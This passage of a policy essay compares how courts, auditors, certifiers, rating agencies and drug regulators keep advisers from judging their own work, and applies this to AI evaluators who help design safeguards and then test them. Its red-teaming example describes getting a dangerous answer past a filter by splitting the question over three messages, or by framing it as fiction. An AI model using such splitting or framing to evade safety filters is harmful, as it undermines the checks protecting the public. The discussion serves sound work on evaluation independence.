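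Hidden ties are more dangerous than disclosed ones. In *EXP v Barker*, a patient claimed that a specialist should have seen an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, on a 1999 brain scan. The defence's only expert had trained the specialist, but the extent of their relationship became clear only in cross-examination, when the expert called the specialist "Simon", according to Deka Chambers' *Tainted Expert Evidence No Answer to Bolam Claim Says Court of Appeal* (2017).

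The judge admitted the expert's evidence, but his confidence in it was "very substantially undermined", according to Anthony Gold's *The importance of an experts conflict of interest*. The case depended on a fine point on which the two sides' experts disagreed. The judge preferred the patient's expert, and the patient won. The Court of Appeal upheld his approach in 2017 (Elliott, 2020, *Full and frank disclosure*). In another English case that year, a judge gave an expert's evidence no weight after the expert failed to disclose a conflict of interest (Exall, 2017, *Expert Witness Given "No Weight at All"*).

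A court that excludes every expert with a certain kind of tie doesn't have to guess how biased each one is. But it may lose sound evidence, and a party with no other expert may lose the case. Arguments over exclusion can also take years. The auditors in *White Burgess* asked for a quick dismissal of the claim in August 2010, and when the Supreme Court ruled on the expert in April 2015, no judge had considered that request on its merits. Giving the evidence less weight avoids these problems, but it works only if the judge learns about the tie and can tell how much difference it might have made.

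### Checks that courts have and most AI evaluations lack

These rules would have different effects on the biologist who advised on a filter in March and reported on it in June. The strict test in *Goldberg* would probably exclude the June report, since a reasonable observer might well think the March advice had affected it. The Canadian test would probably admit it, because the biologist is willing to be fair and shows no clear sign of being unable to. Under *Toth*, whoever relied on the report would have to disclose the March work along with it. In an American federal court, the other side could probably get the March emails, and its own expert could look for topics missing from both the advice and the test. The biologist could also follow the treating doctor's compromise by reporting which attacks the test included and what happened, and letting someone else judge whether the filter was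 good enough.

Courts can hear experts with ties to a case because other people check what they say. The opposing side can call its own expert. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, experts tended to favour whichever side they thought had hired them, but a judge who heard from both sides would at least see that the experts disagreed. Cross-examination lets an opponent ask about an expert's methods, relationships and earlier opinions. A judge with no stake in the result can then decide how much weight to give the evidence.

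Most AI evaluations have none of these checks. Several evaluators may test the same model, but the developer usually invites them all, and none has the job of arguing that the safeguards are too weak. Readers can't cross-examine the biologist, and nobody rules on how much weight the June report deserves. Readers who don't know about the March advice have no reason to discount the report. They can learn about the advice through disclosure rules, but they would still have to guess how much it affected the result.

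Even with all three checks, courts have relied on bad expert evidence. In *White Burgess*, the Supreme Court of Canada noted that lawyers who aren't experts in a field find it hard to cross-examine witnesses who are. It also cited two public inquiries, into the prosecution of Guy Paul Morin and into forensic pathology involving children in Ontario. Both examined miscarriages of justice in which flawed forensic opinions that seemed solid and impartial had played a prominent part.

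## Separation rules in auditing, certification and safety engineering

Auditors, certifiers and safety engineers depend on rules fixed in advance. People rely on thousands of company audits and safety certificates every year, and nobody decides how far to trust each one, as a judge can with an expert in a single case. The rules work best when they are based on facts an outsider can check, such as who owned a firm, what a contract covered and when a job ended.

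Some rules ban people who have done certain work from judging the result. Others set levels of independence and require a higher level when more is at stake.

### Enron and the systems an auditor designs

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after admitting that its accounts had overstated its profits. Its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron's audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. The Powers Report (2002), by a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million, on top of its regular audit fees, for advice on deals with two sets of partnerships involved in the scandal. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on how Enron had treated those deals.

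LIMSWiki's *Sarbanes–Oxley Act* lists Enron, Tyco and WorldCom among the scandals that led Congress to pass the act in 2002. Section 201, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars an accounting firm that audits a public company from providing certain other services to it "contemporaneously with the audit". The banned services include keeping the company's books, valuing its assets, and designing or implementing its financial information systems. The firm may sell the company other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them beforehand.

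Under the detailed rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, an auditor may not design or implement a system that produces information significant to the client's accounts, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't examine the results. The exception ties the ban closely to self-review, because it allows an accounting firm to do technical work for a client if the firm won't have to check that work later.

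The ban covers the whole firm, so colleagues in another office can't do the design work either. It applies during the period the accounts cover and while the audit is under way. But it doesn't require a cooling-off period, which is a fixed time between advising on something and assessing it. As worded, the rule would let a firm that finished designing a system in one year audit a later year's accounts while the company was still using the system. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit corporation that oversees auditors, can grant exemptions case by case, subject to the SEC's review.

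### Rating a product the agency helped to structure

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower or bond is to default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate securities built from bundles of mortgages. A bank could alter a bundle until the agency gave it the rating the bank wanted, and the agency's analysts were in a good position to suggest what to change.

SEC Rule 17g-5 allows credit rating agencies to have some conflicts of interest if they disclose them and have written procedures for managing them. The permitted conflicts listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) include being paid by the company whose bonds the agency rates and selling that company other services. The rule forbids other conflicts outright, such as rating a company in which the analyst directly owns shares, or issuing a rating for a client that supplied at least 10% of the agency's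 net revenue in the previous financial year.

In 2009 the SEC added self-review to the conflicts of interest it prohibits for credit rating agencies. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating if it or any associated person or company, such as a sister firm, has advised the issuer, underwriter or sponsor on the issuer's legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities. The ban has no end date, and disclosing the advice doesn't lift it. The SEC was therefore stricter about agencies that had advised on a product than about agencies that only took payment from its issuer.

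When the SEC adopted the ban, it accepted that a rating agency could still tell a bank that a proposed security would miss the desired rating, and explain why. The bank could then change the security and resubmit it. The agency could not recommend the change, although the SEC acknowledged that feedback and recommendations would sometimes be hard to tell apart.

### Certifying a system after advising on it

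Many companies hire a certification body to confirm that they have a sound management system, meaning the policies and procedures they use to control something like product quality or information security. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for these certifiers, dates from 2015 in its current edition. It defines consultancy as taking part in "establishing, implementation or maintaining" a management system, as quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021). Writing a client's manual counts, and so does giving specific advice or solutions. (European Accreditation is the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers.)

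A certifier, and any organisation it controls, may not offer this kind of consultancy, even to customers who don't want a certificate from it. The ban also covers subjects in which the certifier has no accreditation. Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2019), reports that European accreditors decided that a certifier accredited for quality and environmental systems couldn't advise a client on workplace safety.

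The standard is less strict when the advice came from a separate body that has a relationship with the certifier. It treats such advice as a "significant threat to impartiality", and the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the consultancy ended before certifying the client. Individual auditors who have advised a client must normally wait two years too. One national accreditation body argued that "recognised" meant certifiers could use other precautions, such as openness and a different auditor. According to European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017), a certifier in that position should apply the two-year rule "or a similar mitigation".

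Information security has a stricter rule. A certifier must be independent of whoever internally audits the client's security system, and European Accreditation (2025) confirmed that a conflict of this kind does not lapse after two years.

### Preparing a defence contractor for its assessment

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is an American programme that checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. At its second level, contractors have to meet 110 security requirements, and many must hire an outside firm to assess them. A large consulting industry helps contractors pass.

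*Accreditation Body*, a US federal regulation in the eCFR, bars anyone who served as a consultant to prepare an organisation for any CMMC assessment from taking part in that organisation's second-level assessment within three years. The ban applies to firms as well as individuals. It is broader than Sarbanes-Oxley's list of services because it covers any consulting intended to prepare the client. However, the clause doesn't specify how much help makes someone a consultant.

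The CMMC programme lets the same person advise some clients and assess others. Under another part of the eCFR, a CMMC Certified Professional can advise contractors and also join assessment teams, where a more senior assessor makes the final decisions. This lets the programme use assessors with practical experience while barring them from assessing clients they prepared.

A cooling-off period works better against some sources of bias than others. After two or three years, an adviser may have lost touch with a client and stopped hoping for more work. But the client may still be using a procedure the adviser wrote, and the adviser may still overlook whatever it left out. If the biologist who advised on a filter in March came back three years later, the filter might be gone, or the March list of topics might still be in use after several new versions.

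### Grades of independence

Inspection bodies examine things such as lifts, boilers and building work. Until this year, the international standard ISO/IEC 17020 divided them into three types. A Type A body was independent of everyone involved. A Type B body was an in-house unit that served only its parent organisation. A Type C body could have links to the item it inspected and still work for outside customers. The new edition replaces these with Type A and "Type non-A". It appeared on 27 March 2026, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, and inspection bodies have three years to switch. The CMMC regulation still refers to the 2012 edition.

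*ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's national accreditation body, NATA, describes both types. A Type A body and its staff may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or "similar competitive items". The body also may not belong to a company that does any of these things, or have ties to one through shared owners, directors or contracts that could influence an inspection.

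The wording on competitive items covers firms that a ban on self-review would not. For example, Irregular, which both tests models and develops AI defences, might not qualify as Type A for testing a safeguard that competes with its own products, even if it did not help design that safeguard.

A non-A body needs only to separate inspection from its other work and ensure that nobody inspects an item they designed. An inspection scheme's rules can explicitly let one person do both, as long as this doesn't compromise the results. A body can be Type A for some of its work and non-A for the rest, so a customer has to ask about the specific inspection rather than rely on the body's general reputation.

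IEC 61508 ties the grade to the danger. This international standard covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high. It has four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a safety function may fail up to one time in ten when someone needs it, while at level 4 it must fail less than once in 10,000. In the standard's 2010 edition, the required independence of the final safety assessor rises with the level:

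- At level 1, an independent person is enough. This can be a colleague in the same department who did none of the work under assessment and isn't directly responsible for it.
- At level 2, an independent person may still be enough, but a complex or unfamiliar design calls for an independent department.
- At level 3, the minimum is an independent department, or an independent organisation for a harder design.
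- At level 4, only an independent organisation will do.

An "organisation" in this sense can belong to the same company if it has its own management and resources. Under the standard, novelty is thus a reason for more separation, even though it also makes qualified outsiders hard to find.

The 2016 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software during development, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence requires reviewers who had no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence lets the reviewers choose what to examine and report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the reviewers' budget.

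A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. If the biologist from the earlier example had a separate employer, a protected budget and complete freedom to publish, the biologist would be managerially and financially independent, but not technically independent, having advised on the filter. The standard also describes an "integrated" arrangement, in which reviewers work beside the developers and give them rapid feedback. Managerial and financial independence are meant to compensate for any loss of technical independence that results. They can protect reviewers from pressure but can't give them a fresh view of the design.

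| Rule | Trigger | Who can't judge the work | How long | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 201 | Listed services, including designing the client's financial systems | The whole accounting firm | During the audit and the period the accounts cover | Work the audit won't examine; case-by-case exemptions |
| SEC Rule 17g-5 | Recommendations on the issuer's structure, assets, liabilities or activities | The rating agency | No end date | Explaining the reasons for a rating |
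| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Helping to set up, run or maintain the management system | The certifier, if a related body advised the client; any auditor who did | Usually two years | A similar precaution instead of the wait |
| CMMC | Consulting to prepare the client for an assessment | The consultant, whether a person or a firm | Three years | None in the clause |
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A | Designing, making, supplying or using the item or a competing one | The inspection body and its staff | While the involvement lasts | Shared owners who can't influence the result |
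| ISO/IEC 17020, non-A | Designing, making or maintaining the same item | The person who did it | None stated | A scheme that explicitly allows both |
| IEC 61508 | Work on the part of the project under assessment | The person, department or organisation, depending on the danger | None stated | A separate organisation within the same company |
| IEEE 1012 | Taking part in development | The people who took part | None stated | Weaker forms for less critical systems |

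### Separate branches of one firm

A rule that applies to a firm has to define which companies count as part of it, because certifiers often belong to groups that also sell consultancy. One way is to look at ownership. In European Accreditation's *Question 47.1* (2024), a majority stake counts as control, so a certifier's majority-owned subsidiary can't sell consultancy. Where neither company controls the other, sharing part of a brand name isn't enough to show that they market their services together, but the certifier still has to assess the risk.

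ACCREDIA allows a certifier's wider group to include a consultancy if the certifier has considered the risk and normally waits two years before certifying the consultancy's clients. It also allows a certifier and a consultancy to share premises if they have different clients, or if none of the consultancy's own staff work there except people such as secretaries and administrators.

Freelancers make the boundary harder to draw, partly because the same auditor can fall under different clauses depending on how the contract is written. European Accreditation's *Question 33.15 Consultancy* (2017) describes a case in which one auditor carried out a company's annual check while another auditor who worked for the same certifier was advising the company on the next version of the standard. Many such auditors own one-person consulting businesses. One clause forbids the certifier to subcontract an audit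 to such a business. That clause doesn't apply if the certifier brings in the auditor as an individual, but the certifier must still make sure that earlier relationships don't compromise the audit.

Accreditors may also be unaware of the advice. ACCREDIA's assessors can read a certifier's balance sheet and invoices, but ACCREDIA acknowledges in its guidance that identifying certain other services from these documents is "almost impossible" in practice. The assessors can intervene if other evidence turns up, for example on the certifier's website.

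Separation inside a firm can fail too. In 2020 the SEC found that analysts at the rating agency Morningstar had helped determine or monitor ratings for some clients while also taking part in sales or marketing. For more than a year, the agency had lacked adequate written procedures for keeping the two functions apart. The conflict involved sales rather than self-review, but a firm with one branch advising on safeguards and another testing them would need the same kind of internal barrier.

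A barrier between a firm's advisory and testing branches protects better against self-review than against financial interest. A tester in another branch has no advice of their own to defend, but still benefits when the firm keeps its client. The more the branches share, the less likely the tester is to bring a fresh view. If both use the firm's standard list of threats, for example, both could miss a threat that isn't on it.

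### When qualified assessors are scarce

CMMC shows how hard it is to build a separate profession of assessors. In the programme's early days, some members of its accreditation body owned consulting firms, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021). The body also collected fees from consultants who wanted to use the programme's logo. The regulation now bars people who leave the accreditation body from the programme's activities for a year.

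By August 2026 the programme had more than 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors, according to *Response to the DoW's "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden"* (2026) by The Cyber AB, as the accreditation body is now called. About 2,000 contractors had obtained a second-level certificate since early 2025. When the defence department wrote the rule in 2024, it estimated that nearly 77,000 organisations would eventually need one.

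Each certificate lasts three years, so that estimate implies about 25,500 assessments a year. Every assessment needs at least three certified assessors. In fixed teams of three, 1,100 assessors would form about 367 teams, and each team would have to finish about 70 assessments a year, or more than one a week. The actual workload is lighter for now, because the department is phasing in the requirement and one member of each team only checks quality. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

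The Cyber AB suggested several ways to cut costs in the meantime, such as reducing the minimum team from three assessors to two and dropping a background check that takes months. It didn't suggest letting consultants assess the contractors they had prepared. It also opposed going back to self-assessment, partly because when it had to meet the same security requirements, its self-assessments were less rigorous than a practice assessment and the official one that followed. It explained that internal staff have a conflict of interest, because their bosses may see any flaw they report as a sign of poor performance.

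The three-year ban probably adds little to this shortage. A contractor that takes advice from one of the 110 firms can still choose among the other 109. The same rule would be a much bigger problem in a smaller field. Suppose only four organisations in the world could test an AI model's safeguards against biological weapons, and a developer had consulted three of them. The ban would leave one, which might be busy or might know that the developer had no alternative.

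The graded standards cope better with a shortage of independent assessors because they don't require the greatest independence for every job. A small engineering company can use an independent colleague for a level 1 system and pay for an outside organisation only at level 4. This doesn't help with the most dangerous systems, which require the degree of independence that is hardest to supply.

### Reporting a flaw and prescribing the repair

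Assessors are useful partly because they tell people what is wrong, so few rules forbid all feedback. Most are meant to let assessors report findings but not give advice. Certifiers have long found the two hard to separate. IAF (2023), the international forum of accreditation bodies, listed among its "thorny" issues how an auditor can add value without "overstepping the mark and providing consultancy".

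ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to describe a failure and show the evidence for it. They may point out opportunities for improvement, but may not suggest what caused the failure or recommend specific solutions. The client has to find the cause and propose a repair, which the auditor then reviews. ACCREDIA similarly lets certifiers carry out penetration tests, in which security experts try to break into a client's computers, provided the certifiers manage the risk and don't propose specific solutions.

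The two American financial rules let assessors do more. A rating agency can explain why a security would miss a rating but can't recommend a change. The SEC lets a company's auditor go further, by evaluating the controls in a financial system while someone else is building it and making recommendations to management. The auditor may not design or implement the system. The fields all distinguish judging from designing, but one bars the assessor from suggesting the cause of a problem, another from recommending a change, and another only from designing or implementing the system.

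Wherever the line falls, an assessor can get round it by choosing words carefully. Instead of recommending "You should require a second signature on large payments", the assessor can write "The company could consider whether one signature is enough for large payments". This looks like an opportunity for improvement, but any manager will understand the advice. Some services are also hard to classify. According to ACCREDIA, accreditors couldn't agree in 2015 on whether an energy audit amounted to consultancy, but they did agree that a certifier shouldn't both perform one for a client and certify that client's environmental or energy management system.

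An assessor can also shape a design without giving any advice. For example, a bank could submit ten versions of a security to a rating agency, receive a provisional rating for each, and keep the version with the best rating.

A red-teamer might get a dangerous answer past a filter by splitting the question over three messages. Handing over only the transcript would be reporting a finding, which all of these rules allow. Explaining that the attack worked because the filter reads each message separately would break the certifiers' rule, which bars stating the cause, but not the rating agencies' rule. Only the auditors' rule would allow the red-teamer to recommend that the developer make the filter read the whole conversation, and none of the rules would allow the red-teamer to write the new filter.

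In this example, explaining the flaw practically amounts to prescribing the repair, because a filter that reads messages separately has one obvious fix. But if an attack worked because the model treats a request as harmless when it is part of a story, the developer could retrain the model, add a filter for fiction, or watch for users who send many such requests. A red-teamer who explains that flaw has helped diagnose it without choosing the repair. Explaining a flaw is therefore fairly distinct from prescribing a repair when several repairs are plausible, but hardly distinct when only one is.

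Applying the certifiers' stricter rule to red-teaming would avoid that problem but deprive developers of valuable advice. A company can usually work out why a form wasn't signed, but the reason an attack succeeded against a neural network may be much less clear, and the person who developed the attack over many failed attempts often understands it best. Without that person's explanation, the developer might block only the exact wording of the attack and leave the underlying weakness in place.

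The line also protects against only part of the self-review problem. A red-teamer who only reported a flaw has much less reason to want the repair to work than one who recommended it. That is a good reason to let the red-teamer who only reported the flaw judge whether a borderline answer counts as a failure of the repaired filter.

A safeguard can share a tester's blind spots even if the tester gives no advice. In the earlier example of a safeguard with 20 flaws, the tester never proposed a repair, yet the later rounds still gave a misleadingly clean result. A red-teamer who hands over only transcripts also shapes the safeguard, because the developer strengthens it against the attacks that person could think of. A rule that bars only testers who gave advice would still let this red-teamer run the final test.

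## Medicine regulators that advise applicants before judging them

Medicine regulators openly combine roles that auditors and certifiers must keep separate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advise companies on how to test a new drug, then judge whether the results justify selling it. They are the closest public parallel to the government AI institutes, which both test developers' safeguards and help strengthen them.

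### How the advice works

Before a company can sell a new drug, it usually has to run large "phase 3" trials to confirm that the drug works. These are expensive, and a badly designed trial can't show whether the drug works, however carefully the company runs it. Companies therefore consult the regulator before starting a trial, for example on which patients to include and how to measure the drug's effect.

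Under procedures that the FDA (2026) updated in August, a company requests a meeting in writing and lists its questions, ideally no more than ten. If the FDA agrees, it aims to meet within 30 to 75 days, depending on the type of meeting. The company supplies its trial plans and a summary of its data. FDA staff discuss these among themselves and send preliminary answers a few days before the meeting, which sometimes make the meeting unnecessary. Nobody may record the discussion, but within 30 days the FDA issues minutes, the official record of where the two sides agreed and disagreed. The company can dispute the minutes in writing.

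The FDA can also make a firmer commitment, called a special protocol assessment, by agreeing to a trial's design in advance. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* explains that once testing has begun, the agency can withdraw from the agreement only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. The FDA had withdrawn from fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements since 1997, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*. The rule protects companies from changes to the requirements halfway through a trial, but it also makes it harder for the FDA to reverse advice it later doubts.

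In Europe, a company seeking advice submits its questions with its proposed answers. EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* describes how two members of an expert working party each coordinate a team that drafts a report. The working party discusses the reports and may meet the company, particularly if it disagrees with the company's plan. EMA's committee for human medicines then adopts the final advice. When the company later applies to sell the drug, the same committee appoints two "rapporteurs", who each lead a team that assesses the evidence. The committee votes on an opinion, and the European Commission makes the legal decision.

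EMA limits its advice to future work. A company can ask whether a planned trial includes enough patients, but not whether its finished trials justify approval. The advice binds neither side, although EMA's *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2025) warns companies that they must justify any departure from it. A trial that followed the advice therefore starts with an advantage, even if a new assessor would have preferred a different design.

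Both agencies want to prevent avoidable delays. EMA also wants to keep patients out of trials that produce no useful evidence, and European law lists advising companies among EMA's tasks. In 2017, EMA also argued that early contact gives the people who will evaluate a drug an overview of it, so they can work more efficiently later, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Argues Pre-Submission Activities Under Ombudsman's Radar Are A Legal Requirement*. Accounting firms make a similar argument for selling advice to the companies they audit.

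### The FDA and Biogen

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an Alzheimer's drug that the American company Biogen designed to clear plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Biogen began two phase 3 trials in 2015. It stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee found they were unlikely to show a benefit. When Biogen analysed the data further, the drug seemed to have worked in one trial but not the other.

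*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) gives the fullest account of what followed. It reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by two US House committees, Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. In May 2019 Biogen's head of research discussed the data at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. These included more than 40 meetings of a joint working group, for which Biogen kept the records, according to an FDA reviewer. The investigators found no official record of at least 66 of the calls and email exchanges.

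FDA staff were helping Biogen interpret its existing results, which went well beyond advice on trial design. The FDA would then have to judge whether those results justified approval. EMA's limit on advice is meant to exclude this kind of work.

Some FDA staff were unconvinced. In September 2019 one of the agency's statisticians concluded that there wasn't substantial evidence that the drug worked. The statisticians had taken part in the working group, but after they raised concerns, nobody invited them to its later meetings.

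In November 2020 the FDA consulted an advisory committee of outside experts. The agency and an applicant normally write separate briefing documents for such a committee, but this time the FDA and Biogen wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. In October its staff had asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the FDA had written for its own response into Biogen's part of the document. The FDA's statistics division first learned of the joint document when it received a draft, two or three days before its comments were due. An internal FDA review later found that the document hadn't given the statisticians' view equal weight and seemed to favour approval.

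None of the 11 outside experts recommended approval. In April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also reacted unfavourably. The FDA then switched to accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It chose the reduction in amyloid as that effect. But Dunn had told the advisory committee that the FDA wasn't using amyloid in this way, and the agency had said in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so.

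The FDA asked neither the committee nor the council about the new basis for approval. The director of its biostatistics office dissented, but other senior officials agreed, and the agency approved the drug on 7 June 2021. Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest.

Self-review may have contributed to this outcome, because Dunn's office had worked on the analysis and the briefing document before it recommended approval. But senior officials from other parts of the FDA also supported approval, and patients badly needed new treatments, so the investigation doesn't prove that the joint work caused the decision. It gives stronger evidence that the joint work left the FDA's main internal critics out of important discussions and made it hard for the outside experts to tell the agency's views from the company's.

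### The FDA's defence and the fate of the drug

The FDA's internal review, finished eight days before the approval, found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that a joint briefing document was inappropriate when the agency's own reviewers disagreed so much. But it considered the decision to work closely with Biogen consistent with FDA policy, given the need for Alzheimer's treatments. The FDA told the investigators that its staff often talk to companies at conferences. It also said that data on three drugs had linked amyloid removal to a benefit for patients, and that some of these data were not available when the advisory committee met.

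The House committees called the approval process "rife with irregularities". They recommended that the FDA record all substantive contacts with companies, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its Alzheimer's guidance. They also wanted companies to pass on their own scientists' concerns about a drug. None of these recommendations would stop the same FDA staff from advising a company and then judging its drug. The FDA now promises minutes of formal meetings within 30 days, but most of its contacts with Biogen took place outside such meetings.

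Aducanumab failed commercially. Biogen charged $56,000 a year for it and later cut the price by about half. The drug earned the company only $3 million in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in approved studies. Biogen withdrew its European application the same month. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was abandoning aducanumab and ending the trial meant to confirm that the drug worked.

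The FDA's reasoning about amyloid had some basis. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later, a similar drug from Roche failed in two trials. Neither result settles whether aducanumab works, or whether the FDA had enough evidence to approve it in 2021.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

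In July 2017 Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU bodies, opened an inquiry into EMA's advice to companies. She asked what rules governed companies' contacts with EMA's staff, coordinators and rapporteurs. She was concerned that earlier advice might influence an evaluation, or that the public might think it had. She did not identify any drug for which this had happened.

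According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, published in July 2019, EMA already used different staff for advice and evaluation but had no such rule for the experts who led the work. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs leading the evaluation had also been a coordinator of the advice on the same drug, and in one case each year both had. Only about two-thirds of the drugs had received advice, so the overlap among those was closer to one in seven.

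EMA argued that experts in some fields are so scarce that barring advisers from evaluation could harm public health. It also pointed out that a whole committee decides on each drug. O'Reilly replied that the rapporteurs' reports could strongly influence the committee's debate, although EMA had shown that the committee sometimes disagreed with them. She accepted that an expert could revise earlier advice, but thought it natural for the expert to be reluctant.

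In support of its advice, EMA reported that 15% of companies that had followed it failed to win approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. These figures alone don't show whether the advice led to better trials, assessors were more lenient towards trials their own agency had helped to design, or more capable companies were more likely to follow the advice.

O'Reilly suggested that EMA separate advisers from evaluators as far as possible, and always appoint at least one rapporteur who had played no prominent part in the advice. She also wanted EMA to publish its reasons if it had to use an adviser as an evaluator, and to publish a detailed log of its advice on each drug, naming the experts involved.

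EMA accepted much of this in November 2019. It agreed to introduce a log and to make the advice public once a drug was approved, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019). It also agreed that, "to the greatest extent possible", experts prominently involved in advising a company would not draft the evaluation report. EMA can still use the same expert under that wording when it believes it has no alternative.

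EMA was less willing to disclose advice early or to name everyone involved. During the inquiry it refused to identify staff who attended advice meetings, because it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. It said it could name coordinators in principle, but might have to withhold some names in controversial areas such as animal testing. It still keeps the details of its advice confidential until after approval, arguing that earlier disclosure could discourage research. The published assessment then summarises the company's questions and EMA's advice, and states whether the company followed it. Outsiders can use this to examine a decision afterwards, but not to challenge an evaluation in progress.

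### What carries over to the AI institutes

A company can't sell a new medicine without a regulator's approval, but neither the British AI Security Institute nor the American CAISI licenses AI models. They test by agreement with developers, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute access first. Governments may have other ways to restrict a model, but neither institute has to make a legal decision on a safeguard it helped to improve. The institutes therefore have one fewer occasion to be lenient. They also have less power to set conditions, because a developer that dislikes the conditions can withhold its next model.

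The institutes produce written records, such as the British institute's reports to OpenAI on weaknesses in its safeguards. But the public learns about such advice mainly from what the institutes and developers choose to publish, and there is no equivalent of the summary that EMA routinely publishes for each approved drug. Some of the institutes' work would also be hard to record in minutes, because their daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases was more like the FDA's working group with Biogen than a formal meeting with ten questions.

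The institutes also have no appeals process like the drug agencies', because they make no formal decision to appeal against. In the United States, a company can take a dispute above the division that reviewed its drug, and in Europe it can ask EMA to re-examine an unfavourable opinion. These appeals mainly protect companies from an overly strict regulator and offer little protection against one that is too lenient towards a product it helped to develop. Critics of aducanumab's approval had to rely on letters, resignations and a congressional investigation.

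Drug regulators' advice also differs from the institutes' in a way that makes self-review less of a problem. The regulators mostly advise on how to test a drug, and the company then runs the trial. If the drug doesn't help patients, a well-run trial can show this whatever the adviser expected. The AI institutes point out flaws in the safeguard and then run the next round of attacks, so they can miss the same flaw both when advising and when testing.

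EMA's argument about scarce experts applies even more strongly to AI. At the time of the inquiry, EMA's committee had members from 30 countries and could call on assessors from their national agencies, which helps explain how it avoided overlap between coordinators and rapporteurs in about 90% of evaluations. An AI institute has far fewer people to choose from, especially for tests that require secret knowledge of weapons. It could still assign different employees to advice and evaluation, as EMA does with its own staff. But the FDA's statisticians worked in a separate office from Dunn's, and the working group still met without them.

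## Disclosing an evaluator's part in the design

AI evaluators have become fairly open about who pays them and what access they get. But the conflict-of-interest rules they describe publicly don't specifically cover evaluators who helped design the safeguard they are testing.

### What AEF-1 covers

AEF-1 is the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's invitation to the forum's public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, listed speakers from organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. SecureBio helped develop the standard, as did METR, according to its *Careers* page. The evaluators therefore wrote the rules that readers use to judge them, which may help explain why the rules mostly cover what developers might do to evaluators.

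*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a check on whether a particular evaluation met certain minimum conditions. The evaluator should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally examine its internal workings. It also needs enough time, enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results.

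AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are mainly about money and control. In SecureBio's account of how it applies them, an evaluator's funding never depends on its results, no developer has organisational or financial control over its work, and each public report discloses any funding. Kalkar and colleagues report that the standard also requires people to step aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the developer.

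The unpaid biologist who advised on a filter in March and tested it in June would satisfy all of these rules. SecureBio also discloses "other potential conflicts of interest relevant to the assessment", and the March advice could come up there. But that depends on whether the biologist thinks of it as a conflict, and someone who was only trying to make the filter better may not. (SecureBio presents its list as key examples from AEF-1, so the standard may ask for more.)

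Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and other resources. In self-review, the evaluator has influenced the safeguard, so the biologist's test could meet this definition too.

Two other proposals use broader wording. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on AI audits, asks for the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how they were selected and paid. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers' agreements with embedded evaluators could require the evaluators to disclose relevant financial, professional or personal conflicts. "Professional" could well include the March advice, but evaluators would again have to decide for themselves whether it did.

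A direct question would leave less to evaluators' judgement. A standard could require them to say whether anyone who ran, scored or approved the evaluation had earlier advised on the safeguard, supplied material for it, or tested a version that the developer then changed. Answering yes wouldn't mean that the evaluator had done anything wrong, and most experienced evaluators would have to answer yes fairly often.

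### Three evaluators' policies

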